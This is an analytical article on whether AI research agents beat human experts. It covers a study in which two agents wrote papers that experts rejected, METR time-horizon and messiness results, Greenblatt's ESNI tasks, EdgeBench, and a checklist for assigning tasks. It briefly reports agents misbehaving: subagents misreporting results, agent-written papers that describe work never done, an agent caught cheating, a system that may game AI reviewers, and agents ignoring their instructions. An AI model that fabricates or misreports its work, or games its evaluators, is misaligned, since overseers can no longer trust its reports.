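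The first paper is about whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a "trait space" and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to provide a method for shifting chosen traits, evidence on whether the traits change independently, and at least one test on a behaviour it had not trained.

The second paper is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy falls when new data differ from the examples it was given, and the true answers often arrive late or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, stays silent when the data change harmlessly, and relies on something specific to this kind of model. This looks closer to a scored task, since anyone can measure how often an alarm is right, but the agent still had to choose the datasets, the changes to test and the methods to compare against,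 and decide when a result was good enough to publish.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had $3,000 in model credits, separate GPU credits, its own Linux machine and access to the open web. The agents initially had five days. After they submitted drafts that their own reviews had marked "Weak Reject", Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice on either research question. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

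### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduces every result. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

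The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the personality paper's originality. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. They were also interested in a minor finding in the personality paper, that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. In the TabPFN paper, Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, saw only one respectable result, an alarm for harmful changes in the data that beat two earlier methods on artificial changes. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones, not far above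 the 0.5 of random guessing. The agent had not run the two earlier methods on the real changes.

Both projects went wrong early. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. It tried the first of three methods, saw basic positive results and ignored the other two. Much later, it tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's inner workings offer no advantage for this task.

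Tests as small as the agents' can easily miss an idea that works. If a small test detects a working idea only 30% of the time, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will drop a good one 70% of the time. If two of its six ideas are good, it will drop both about half the time.

Slow results don't explain these failures well. The agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, or one every two hours and twenty minutes, so it was getting answers quickly and relied on them too much. The agents didn't run out of money either, since one spent just over a third of its model credits and the other about 40%. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a separate evaluation of research agents, also concludes that computing power is not the bottleneck.

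The task Kirgis and colleagues set may have contributed to the TabPFN agent's negative result, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed. The team thinks a human researcher would have started again while there was still time.

### The agents' own reviews

Each agent could send its draft to a second agent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The table lists the original authors' main criticisms next to the final reviews the agents obtained this way.

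| Paper | Original authors' criticism | Agent's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The purpose of the trait space is unclear, since changing weights works no better than the rival method | The paper makes no clear claim about control, only about measurement |
| Personality | The writing is dense and so hedged that it hides what the agent did | One hedged passage runs to 40 lines and argues with imaginary reviewers |
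| Personality | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personality | A key measure is weak and perhaps circular | A fixed word list may measure topic rather than wordiness |
| Personality | The training data are few, with little reason given for their size or coverage | Training on a harmless tone and finding no harmful actions is close to true by definition |
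| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't show that no signal exists | The failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper adds little to earlier work | The method is off the shelf, and the result largely confirms what people already believed |
| TabPFN | The paper is unclear and poorly validated | The comparison uses the agent's own versions of rival methods instead of their released code |

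The agents failed even though the reviews they received contained most of the experts' objections. The serious objections appeared in a long list with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who helped grade the personality paper, saw the agent's hypotheses become narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

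Across 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. It might be able to recognize poor research, in which case developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents, or it might reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell which, because both papers were poor. Giving the same reviewer the two human papers would be a simple check.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, was the only lenient one of the three outside AI reviewers that the agents could use. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* warns against trusting this tool on its own.

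### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether the model or the harness was at fault, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness used another copy of the model to review the paper and then sent the agent back to work.

The second agent also ran experiments that were too small, reported a negative result and contributed nothing new. Its figures had formatting errors, and it left out the appendices. It did find a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agent relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

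Sol had the opposite budgeting problem, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen method at scale and only a few hundred dollars for writing. An instruction to spend more would have suited Opus 4.8 but made Sol's problem worse.

More reasoning did help. In pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the original authors. After the pilots, the team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems.

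### How much two rejections prove

Conferences also reject many papers written by people, and NeurIPS committees often disagree about the same paper. The two human papers were only submissions, so a committee could have rejected them. People also fail at research tasks that have a score. On RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues found that 18% of experts' eight-hour attempts scored zero and only 24% matched or beat the reference solutions.

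The low marks make this objection weaker. Random variation between reviewers matters most for papers near the borderline, and graders who knew the questions thoroughly placed these two well below it. But the graders are co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They have published the reviews so that others can check their judgment.

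Two attempts are too few to give a useful success rate. With no successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 84%. Before the collaborators saw any results, their median estimate of the chance that a paper would get at least a "Weak Accept" was 30%. If that estimate was right, both papers would still fail 49% of the time. The detailed logs are better evidence than the count, because they show the same mistakes in both projects and with two different models. *AI as Normal Technology's AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, reports that reading the logs took over a hundred hours.

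The study also did not test a human researcher with the same budget. The original teams spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. A researcher with six days and $3,000 might also have produced a weak paper, so the study shows that these agents did not reach the standard of a good conference paper, but it is weaker evidence of how they compare with a person given the same resources. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed the outcome, since the agents left much of their budget unused.

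Gusev and Bernal Neira are much more optimistic, based on a different kind of research. They gave groups of agents a topic, papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents wrote notes, formal proofs and drafts of whole papers on five subjects in optimization and the physical sciences. The researchers found no major error in the part they checked, and believe agents can already do much of the routine theoretical work in such areas.

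The two studies are compatible, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step but not whether a set of personality traits was worth studying. Gusev and Bernal Neira also make a weaker claim. They say only that the output deserves a review, which they expect would take them months.

### Judging ideas and papers without a score

The graders thought well of the agents' first hypotheses, but that is weak evidence that the hypotheses would have worked. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' opinions of research ideas before and after people had tried them. When reviewers saw only the written ideas, they rated a language model's as more novel than those of human experts. Then 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers graded the resulting short papers without knowing whether the model or a human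 expert had proposed each idea.

Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of the measures. People carried out both sets of ideas, so bad coding by an agent can't explain the drop. But the model was from 2024, so the study would have to be repeated to show whether current models have the same weakness.

An AI reviewer is a cheaper substitute for a score, but a system can learn to produce whatever the reviewer rates highly. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes an agent system whose papers received higher average ratings than human papers from top conferences. AI agents gave these ratings, and the system also revises its papers in response to simulated peer review, so it may have become good at getting high ratings from AI reviewers in particular. The paper also reports that the system's methods outperform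 the best human ones, a claim about measured performance that does not depend on the reviewers' ratings.

Experts still need to read the work that newer models produce. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports a Carnegie Mellon test in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and materials science, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements set by the scientists who proposed the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the agent had not done.

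GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check, but it also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. The invented work is a worse problem than any that Kirgis and colleagues found in the final papers they examined. In their study, subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught the error each time.

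### Agents that design their own measures

An engineer without a score can often create one, for example by collecting 200 customer calls and asking staff to grade summaries of them. In November 2026, the startup Synthetic Sciences presented a benchmark that tests whether agents can do something similar. *Radar Digital's FrontierML* describes 25 open machine-learning problems, including training language models without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients. Agents have 12 hours and can use H100 GPUs, scientific papers, datasets, and tools for making artificial data.

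The agents design their own experiments and measures of progress, and decide how far to trust them. A fixed final evaluation, which the agents can't see, then scores the method or model they produce. An agent can aim for a high score only by working out what a good solution should do.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average of five models, 0.523 on a normalized scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No model reached the benchmark's "high-performance level" on any problem. Radar Digital doesn't explain what that level is or how the scores were scaled, and it gives no human results, so 0.523 doesn't necessarily mean about half of what an expert would achieve.

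The result also doesn't show how much hiding the score hurt the agents' performance, because the problems may be too hard for them even with a visible score. Testing a second group of agents that could see the score while they worked would answer that. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, so other researchers could run this comparison.

### Long tasks at OpenAI

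In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

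This means that agents and people work together on most successful long tasks at OpenAI. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of this length in October. If that figure includes successes that needed human help, and more than half of the successes still needed it, agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks alone.

The figure is weak evidence about work with slow results, because a long task can give quick feedback. An agent that spends eight hours fixing a program may test it every minute. The figure also doesn't show how much help people gave, which could have been one short answer or a new plan. A junior researcher would probably ask a colleague something during a day's work too, but there is no human figure for comparison.

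The figure also gives little evidence of how agents handle unclear goals. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, and that people still set priorities and assessed results. A person had therefore already decided that most of the tasks in the figure were worth doing.

### What delay does to an agent

One project in mathematics had a clear goal but a long wait for the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours, and independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing it when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. If the proof holds, agents can work towards a result for days when they can recognize success. But they can check many steps of a proof along the way,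 and an engineer waiting for a three-week training run cannot check progress like this.

Agents also lose track of their instructions on long projects. The two agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on and later ignored them. Each also had one paid credit for the best available review tool, but only one used it. An agent's working memory fills up over several days, and the harness has to replace older material with summaries that may leave out a rule. Slow experiments make such lapses more likely, because the agent may have forgotten why it started an experiment by the time the result arrives.

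These cases can't show how much the delay itself matters, because the tasks differ in many other ways. A direct test would use one task with a fixed score, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and hold back each result for a minute, an hour or a day. If every agent had the same number of trials, any difference would come from the waiting. A second version would give every agent the same total time, so agents with slower results would also have fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

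## Which features of a task predict an agent's advantage

Researchers have proposed at least six features of a task that could predict whether an agent will do better than an expert. When agents lose, for example, researchers blame features such as slow results and unclear goals. A reliable predictor would let an engineer choose between an agent and a specialist before paying for either, but researchers have tested few of these features directly, and the findings are mixed.

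### Six proposed predictors

An agent can use a fixed score to check whether its last change helped, then keep or undo that change. A fixed score is part of what Wijk and colleagues mean by clear objectives.

When trials are fast and take little compute, an agent can make up for poor judgment by running many of them. An expert may have better ideas but can't test nearly as many. If each of the agent's ideas has a 3% chance of working, the agent has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten trials and a 95% chance in a hundred.

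Agents should do better on tasks that familiar methods can solve, because a language model has read far more papers and code than any engineer and can recall a known technique instead of inventing one. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the use of familiar methods a condition of the tasks he expects agents to do best.

Agents tend to do better on tasks that take humans less time, the measure METR bases its time horizons on. A longer task has more steps at which an agent can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a 69-step task about half the time.

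An agent should find more easy gains on a task that has had little prior optimization. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, earlier work uses up the easy gains faster than the hard ones only if agents did it, though engineers often assume that any earlier work does.

An agent should have a greater advantage on tasks with few unstated requirements, because it can work only from what it has been told or can find out. For example, a small language model can meet every stated accuracy target and still be useless because it takes a minute to produce each token. An engineer on the project would know without being told that the model had to be faster.

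### Greenblatt's ESNI tasks

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt combines several of these predictors in a category he calls ESNI. ES stands for software engineering tasks whose results are easy and cheap to verify. NI limits the category to tasks that need little new ideation, meaning they need only ideas already on the internet.

On some tasks, an agent can write its own tests and use them to keep improving its program for a very long time. Mistakes do little harm because the next test reveals them. This works best when small improvements add up and good tests are easy to write and run.

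Easy checking also lets developers train their models on similar tasks. Greenblatt thinks agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only a developer can check during training. He thinks the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If he is right, what an agent can measure during its own run matters more than what its developer could train it on.

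He estimated that in March 2026 the best public models could complete half of the ESNI tasks that take a person between a month and several years. Those tasks are about 20 times as long as the tasks in METR's collection that the models could complete half the time. He had expected them to be 4 times as long. For tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thinks the length at which models succeed half the time is a third to a half of the length for METR's tasks.

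Much of the evidence comes from Greenblatt's own tests. He ran agents on two software projects that would take people an estimated 3 to 30 years, and judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of work. On an AI research task that people had already optimized heavily, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by adjusting what was there. This supports the idea that prior optimization hurts agents, but the research task also needed better ideas and more careful use of computing than the software projects did. Greenblatt hasn't said what the tasks were, so others can't check his estimates.

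In his view, most machine-learning research falls outside the category because the results are expensive to check or the work depends on judgment. Writing a faster version of a precisely specified model fits, since the agent can compare its output with that of a slow version known to be correct. Improving a harness or a prompt against a cheap benchmark also fits. Speeding up a full-scale training run often doesn't, because only an expensive run can show whether the change is safe.

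A reader commenting on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offered another explanation, that the work is easy to divide. Someone who knows little about a project can pick one failing test, fix the fault and leave. A large team of such people could finish the project even if each worked on it for only a few days. Greenblatt broadly agreed. If the reader is right, agents would do worse than ESNI suggests on tasks that are easy to check but impossible to divide.

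Another commenter points out a problem with treating these tasks as long chains of easy steps. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, the tasks an agent completes half the time would be log(0.5)/log(0.9), or 6.6, times as long as those it completes 90% of the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working year would then have a 90% horizon of almost two months, but Greenblatt expects it to be hours or days. The commenter suggests some tasks contain a "trap", a part that needs an idea or good judgment, and Greenblatt holds a similar view. An engineer should therefore consider the hardest single part of a task as well as its total length.

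### How well human working time predicts success

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested the working-time predictor for METR. They collected 170 tasks, which take skilled people from one second to 30 hours, and ran each agent about eight times on each task. Their formula for an agent's chance of success is

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

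Here t is the time people need, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

The logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates across tasks. The wide range of times, from one second to 30 hours, makes such a strong relationship more likely. Human time would probably predict much less of the variation among tasks that all take a day or more.

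The prediction also depends on whose completion time is used. When METR gave outside contractors some of its own coding issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. One issue, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The agents failed it in all 30 attempts. Engineers can better predict an agent's success from the time a capable newcomer would need, since someone who knows the code may find a task easy thanks to knowledge the agent lacks.

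One of the paper's main authors has since written for METR about some exceptions. Agents' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the agents' success. The author doesn't know why, since price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

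### METR's 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues then asked what makes some tasks harder than their length suggests. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be common in real work and difficult for agents. The table groups these factors by the closest predictor, but the grouping is not from Kwa and colleagues.

| Closest predictor | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Fixed score | A person does part of the scoring; the agent doesn't know exactly what counts; the task gives no way to check an answer during the run |
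| Cheap, fast trials | The agent has a limited resource, such as a fixed number of score checks; it can't easily return to the starting state; an early mistake can lower the score for good |
| Familiar methods | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty; the agent must find out things it couldn't know in advance |
| Few unstated requirements | Meeting the stated conditions isn't enough for a useful result; the task comes from real work and nobody has simplified it |
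| None of the six | The environment changes by itself; causes are hard to tell apart; an opponent exploits mistakes; several processes need coordinating in real time; the agent must modify itself or build a tool; the agent must improve its own general abilities |

Two contractors and a researcher marked each of the 16 factors as present or absent, and a task's messiness score was the number present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" a score between 9 and 15.

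Each extra point of messiness lowered a task's success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate its length predicts. A task with a messiness score of 8 would have a success rate about 39 points below that of a task of the same length and average messiness.

Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not (R² = 0.251). The score weights every factor equally and can't show which ones hurt agents' performance. Kwa and colleagues warn that they picked factors partly because they had seen current models struggle with them, which probably exaggerates the effect. The newest model in the study, o3, is from 2025.

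Agents improved on both messy and clean tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, their success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner half.

In one small experiment, an agent did better when a task was made messier. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents and gave the files meaningless names. People needed 53 minutes, up from 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The new instructions left out the name, so o1 searched more widely. If the roughly one hundred runs were split evenly between the two versions, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the logs show that a detail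 of wording can affect an agent's success more than a general feature of the task does.

### A test of about 25 features on newer models

A 2026 analysis tested predictors one at a time on METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment with an agent's tools and marked about 25 features as present or absent. These features included whether an agent can easily check its exact score, whether the task resembles the model's training data, and whether known approaches are enough to solve it. Other predictors, including a version of ESNI, combined several features.

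The author measured the residual, which is the gap between an agent's actual success rate and the rate predicted by the task's length, and averaged it over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex). For each feature, the author calculated its correlation with the residual, the difference in average residual between tasks with and without the feature, and how well the feature predicted whether agents would do better or worse than expected.

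The author named three features in advance as the most promising. One covered tasks that agents can solve by combining known approaches and keeping whatever raises the score, or that are simple enough not to need this. Another was ESNI without the requirement that the task be software engineering. All three had small effects with wide error ranges, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Among the wider set of features, only the sufficiency of known approaches had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant on one of the three measures.

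The author called the approach unpromising but still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. The choice of tasks could have hidden this pattern, because a feature that nearly every task shares can't explain why agents do better on some of them. All the tasks are scored automatically, so they can't show how agents do without a fixed score, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

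The labels may also be wrong, since the author checked only a few of GPT-5.4's judgments. Human times are noisy, and an agent caught cheating scored zero even on a task it could have solved without cheating. The result is therefore weak evidence against the predictors, but better evidence against relying on a simple checklist within a group of similar, well-specified tasks.

METR's messiness score may have worked better because it added up 16 weak signals, whereas this analysis mostly looked at features separately. METR also used older models and human labels, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

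### How scores grow during a run

A fixed score should help agents most if they learn from it. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measures whether they do, using 134 tasks, 39 of them in science and machine learning. Agents work for at least 12 hours. At any time, they can run their own tests or submit work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or other feedback. Five models each attempted every task three times.

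Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's best score so far follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β is its steepness. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 51.3 after 12. A ceiling of 55, a halfway time of 48 minutes and a β of 0.97 reproduce its published scores to within about 0.3 points. On this curve, another 12 hours would add less than two points.

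ByteDance Seed calls this a scaling law because the curve fits closely (an average R² of 0.998). The best score so far can never fall, and averaging smooths out the jumps, which makes the close fit less surprising. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The curve also relates scores to time rather than to the amount of feedback. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 with fewer submissions, so asking for a score more often isn't enough to win.

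The average curve is a poor guide for an engineer with one task, because single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. An agent running on GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions on a task that involved reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. Much of its progress came in one hour, after the feedback had shown which part of the result was weakest.

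A separate comparison shows that agents learn from feedback. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours without a break or in six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. If only the number of attempts mattered, the restarts would have scored higher, so the agent must have gained something from its earlier attempts.

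These results support the reasoning behind the fixed-score predictor but don't test the predictor. Every task in *EdgeBench* provides feedback, so there are no tasks without feedback to compare them with. ByteDance Seed recorded how long experts would need, 57.2 hours on average, but didn't plot experts' scores over time. The curves therefore can't show when a person would overtake an agent.

### Six task types against six predictors

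The table rates each type of machine-learning task on the six predictors. "Yes" means the feature is present and should favour the agent. Prior optimization refers to earlier work on the result the agent has to beat. The ratings are judgments, and several types contain both easy and hard cases.

| Task type | Fixed score | Cheap, fast trials | Familiar methods | Short human time | Little prior optimization | Few unstated requirements | Result so far |
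|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Varies | Yes, if tested alone | The newest model beats experts alone; others mostly need advice |
| Training recipes | Yes | Varies | Yes | For small gains | Varies | Mostly | Agents lead on small budgets, people on large ones |
| Predictive models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Yes | Medals in about three quarters of old contests; usually short of recent research results |
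| Post-training | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | On narrow targets | On narrow targets | Ahead on a few single tests, far behind overall |
| New methods | Yes | No | No | No | No | Mostly | Far behind, with rare successes |
| Open research questions | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Experts rejected both papers |

A fixed score clearly does not guarantee agents an advantage. They had one when they tried to match SDPO and on six recent prediction problems, where they mostly fell short of the best human result. It is harder to tell whether agents need a fixed score, because only one row covers tasks without one, and that row draws on two papers.

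Trials that take little time and compute help explain why Opus 4.8 matched experts on kernels when given written advice, while Fable 5 didn't match the SDPO paper's authors when given the paper. But the agent that studied TabPFN got an answer every couple of hours and still failed, so quick answers aren't sufficient. Small, quick trials aren't strictly necessary either, since Amazon's tuning agent produced faster recipes than the company's experts even though one trial could occupy 128 GPUs. However, its developers had built it on the same models.

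Familiarity of methods best fits the results in the table. Agents have clear wins in all four rows where the methods are mostly known, and almost none in the other two. Familiarity looks close to necessary for a reliable win, but it doesn't guarantee one. Agents did not get far with known methods on competition mathematics in post-training, or on predicting transformer temperatures when they had to choose the model themselves.

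How long a task takes humans predicts an agent's advantage well within some task types. In old prediction contests, for example, one agent won medals far less often on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Human working time is a poor predictor across task types, since agents have matched attention kernels that take expert teams months to write. Those kernels are easy to test, which fits Greenblatt's view that being easy to check can make up for a task's length.

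How much people have already optimized a task mostly affects how large an agent's win can be. Agents sped up poorly optimized training code far more than a record-holding program, and in tests by Moukpe and colleagues they never improved results on the heavily studied CIFAR images. A lack of earlier work doesn't necessarily make a problem easy, since agents also failed on the open research questions, where they had little to compete with.

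Unstated requirements are the best-supported of the six predictors, although they mainly predict when an apparent win will shrink. The evidence often comes from judging the same work twice. Kernels that won when tested alone lost much of their advantage in complete models, and Opus 4.8's gain on the NanoGPT speedrun shrank after the maintainer rejected some of its changes. The agent, the method and the resources needed for a trial were the same in both judgments, so they can't explain the drop.

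### Why the predictors are hard to separate

The features tend to occur together. Open research questions, for example, lack a fixed score, have many unstated requirements, and take people months. Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks were usually longer. With six rows and six predictors, some choice of weights would fit almost any set of results, so the table can rule out simple rules but can't show how much each feature matters.

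Developers also train models on tasks they can score and, according to a piece written for METR, anything a program can grade can become a training task. A fixed score might therefore predict success because the model practised on similar tasks, even if the score did not help it during the run. Greenblatt's ranking suggests that the score does help during the run, but the ranking is based on his impressions.

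The choice of benchmark tasks also biases the evidence. Designers need tasks that are practical to score, and a METR researcher says they mostly choose ones that models can't do yet but might be able to do within a year or two. ByteDance Seed looked for tasks with room for continuous improvement and excluded those that depend mainly on vision. As a result, researchers have thousands of scored attempts to study but very few careful tests of unscored work.

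Selective reporting can make a useless predictor look good. Suppose that agents beat experts in 30% of attempts whether or not the task has a fixed score. If teams publish 90% of the wins and 30% of the losses on scored tasks, the published success rate will be 56%. If they publish wins and losses equally often on unscored tasks, the published rate for those tasks will be 30%. A reader would conclude that a fixed score nearly doubles the agent's chances.

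Whether a task seems possible to score can depend on the models attempting it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes 12 models' attempts to reproduce an experiment from a paper on AI safety. Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5 when graded as right or wrong, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a scoring program would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unsuitable for scoring. This is only one task, and the person who ran the test wrote the list of requirements, but it is a reason not to treat today's unscored tasks as permanently out of reach.

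"Hard to verify" is also too broad a label, as *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* argues. One reader of that essay expects agents to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check long before they take over the other kinds.

### An experiment to separate them

Comparing more task types wouldn't solve these problems, because new types would mix the features too. A better experiment would change the features of the same task one by one. Take a kernel or a small training program, and prepare versions that differ in five ways:

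- the worker sees the score or doesn't
- results arrive at once or after a delay
- the instructions describe a suitable method or leave it out
- the starting code is plain or already optimized
- the instructions list every requirement or omit some that the final test checks

Combining the features in every possible way would give 32 versions. A standard statistical design needs only 16 of them to estimate the effect of each feature and of each pair of features. An experimenter can't switch human working time on or off, but could vary it by choosing base tasks that take people from a few hours to several weeks.

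Twelve base tasks in 16 versions each would give 192 comparisons between an agent and an expert. That is enough for an 80% chance of detecting a feature that raises the agent's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. If each expert worked for eight hours per comparison at $150 an hour, the experts would cost about $230,000. The study would need at least 16 experts, because nobody could fairly attempt two versions of the same task. Tasks that take weeks would need partial scores, or the experts would need more time and the cost would rise.

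Hiding the score would also help separate the effects of training from those of feedback. A model that has practised on similar tasks keeps the benefit of that practice without the score, so any drop in performance must come from losing the feedback.

ByteDance Seed has released tools that would allow a smaller first experiment. Its software scores an agent's work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, and 51 of the tasks are public. Researchers could run each public task three times with the judge's feedback and three times without it, which would take about 3,700 hours of agent time, a tenth of what the original study used. Agents could still write their own tests, so the difference in scores would show what the judge's feedback adds to an agent's own checks. To find out whether the feedback changes the agent's advantage over experts, researchers would also have to test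 experts under both conditions.

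## Judging a new task before assigning it

Until someone runs such an experiment, an engineer can't look up whether an agent or an expert will do better on a new task. She can learn a lot from eight steps:

1. Write down the score and what it leaves out.
2. Time one trial.
3. Measure the seed noise.
4. Look for known methods.
5. Estimate the room left for improvement.
6. Run a small pilot.
7. Revalidate the result.
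8. Count the review time.

The first five are cheap, and any of them can show that the pilot isn't worth running.

Three invented tasks illustrate the steps:

- The kernel task is to speed up one GPU kernel in a company's language-model service. A test takes 2 minutes, so an agent can run 720 trials a day.
- The schedule task is to shorten the training schedule of a small language model without raising its loss. A run takes 20 minutes, which allows 72 a day.
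- The data-mixture task is to choose the mix of text for a larger model. Each mixture needs a week-long training run, and then people assess the model's answers.

The costs, prices and noise levels for these tasks are invented too, except where a source is named.

### The score and what it leaves out

The engineer has to decide which requirements go into the score, which become pass-or-fail checks, and which a person will judge. For the kernel, speed is the score and correct output on every input size is a check. A reviewer has to judge whether colleagues could maintain the code.

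Even a heavy penalty in the score can't replace a separate check for violations. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) had an agent tune small networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. The score for the docking task was the final distance from the target in metres plus ten times the share of time spent inside a forbidden zone. One step in 240 inside the zone would have added only 0.04 to the score, so Jain and Linares also rejected any network that entered the zone at all.

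The schedule task's score doesn't measure whether the shorter schedule also works on the bigger models the company will train later. The data mixture task has no score until someone writes instructions for the assessors. Two assessors can test the instructions by rating the same 50 answers. If they agree only slightly more often than chance, the instructions aren't ready.

If a reviewer later rejects a high-scoring result for a reason missing from the list, the engineer should add that reason and score the earlier results again.

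### Timing one trial

The time for a trial should include everything between the edit and the score. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of three students' attempt to break the NanoGPT speedrun record, reports that starting with shorter sequences made each training step faster, but every change of length forced the program to recompile. With three stages, compiling took more time than the shorter sequences saved.

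If a full trial is slow, the engineer can use a faster substitute. Fortune quotes Karpathy's plan for agents to tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". For the data mixture, a small model that trains in three hours would allow eight trials a day instead of one a week.

The substitute is useful only if it ranks mixtures in the same order as the full run. If the company has already trained four mixtures at full size, the engineer can train the small model on the same four and compare the rankings. They would match by chance only once in 24 times, so a match is good evidence that the substitute works. If they clearly differ, she needs a different substitute. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, Kimi K3 tuned part of an optimizer in a quick simulation until it looked nearly perfect, but real training gave a slightly higher loss than before.

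### How noise cuts the number of decisions

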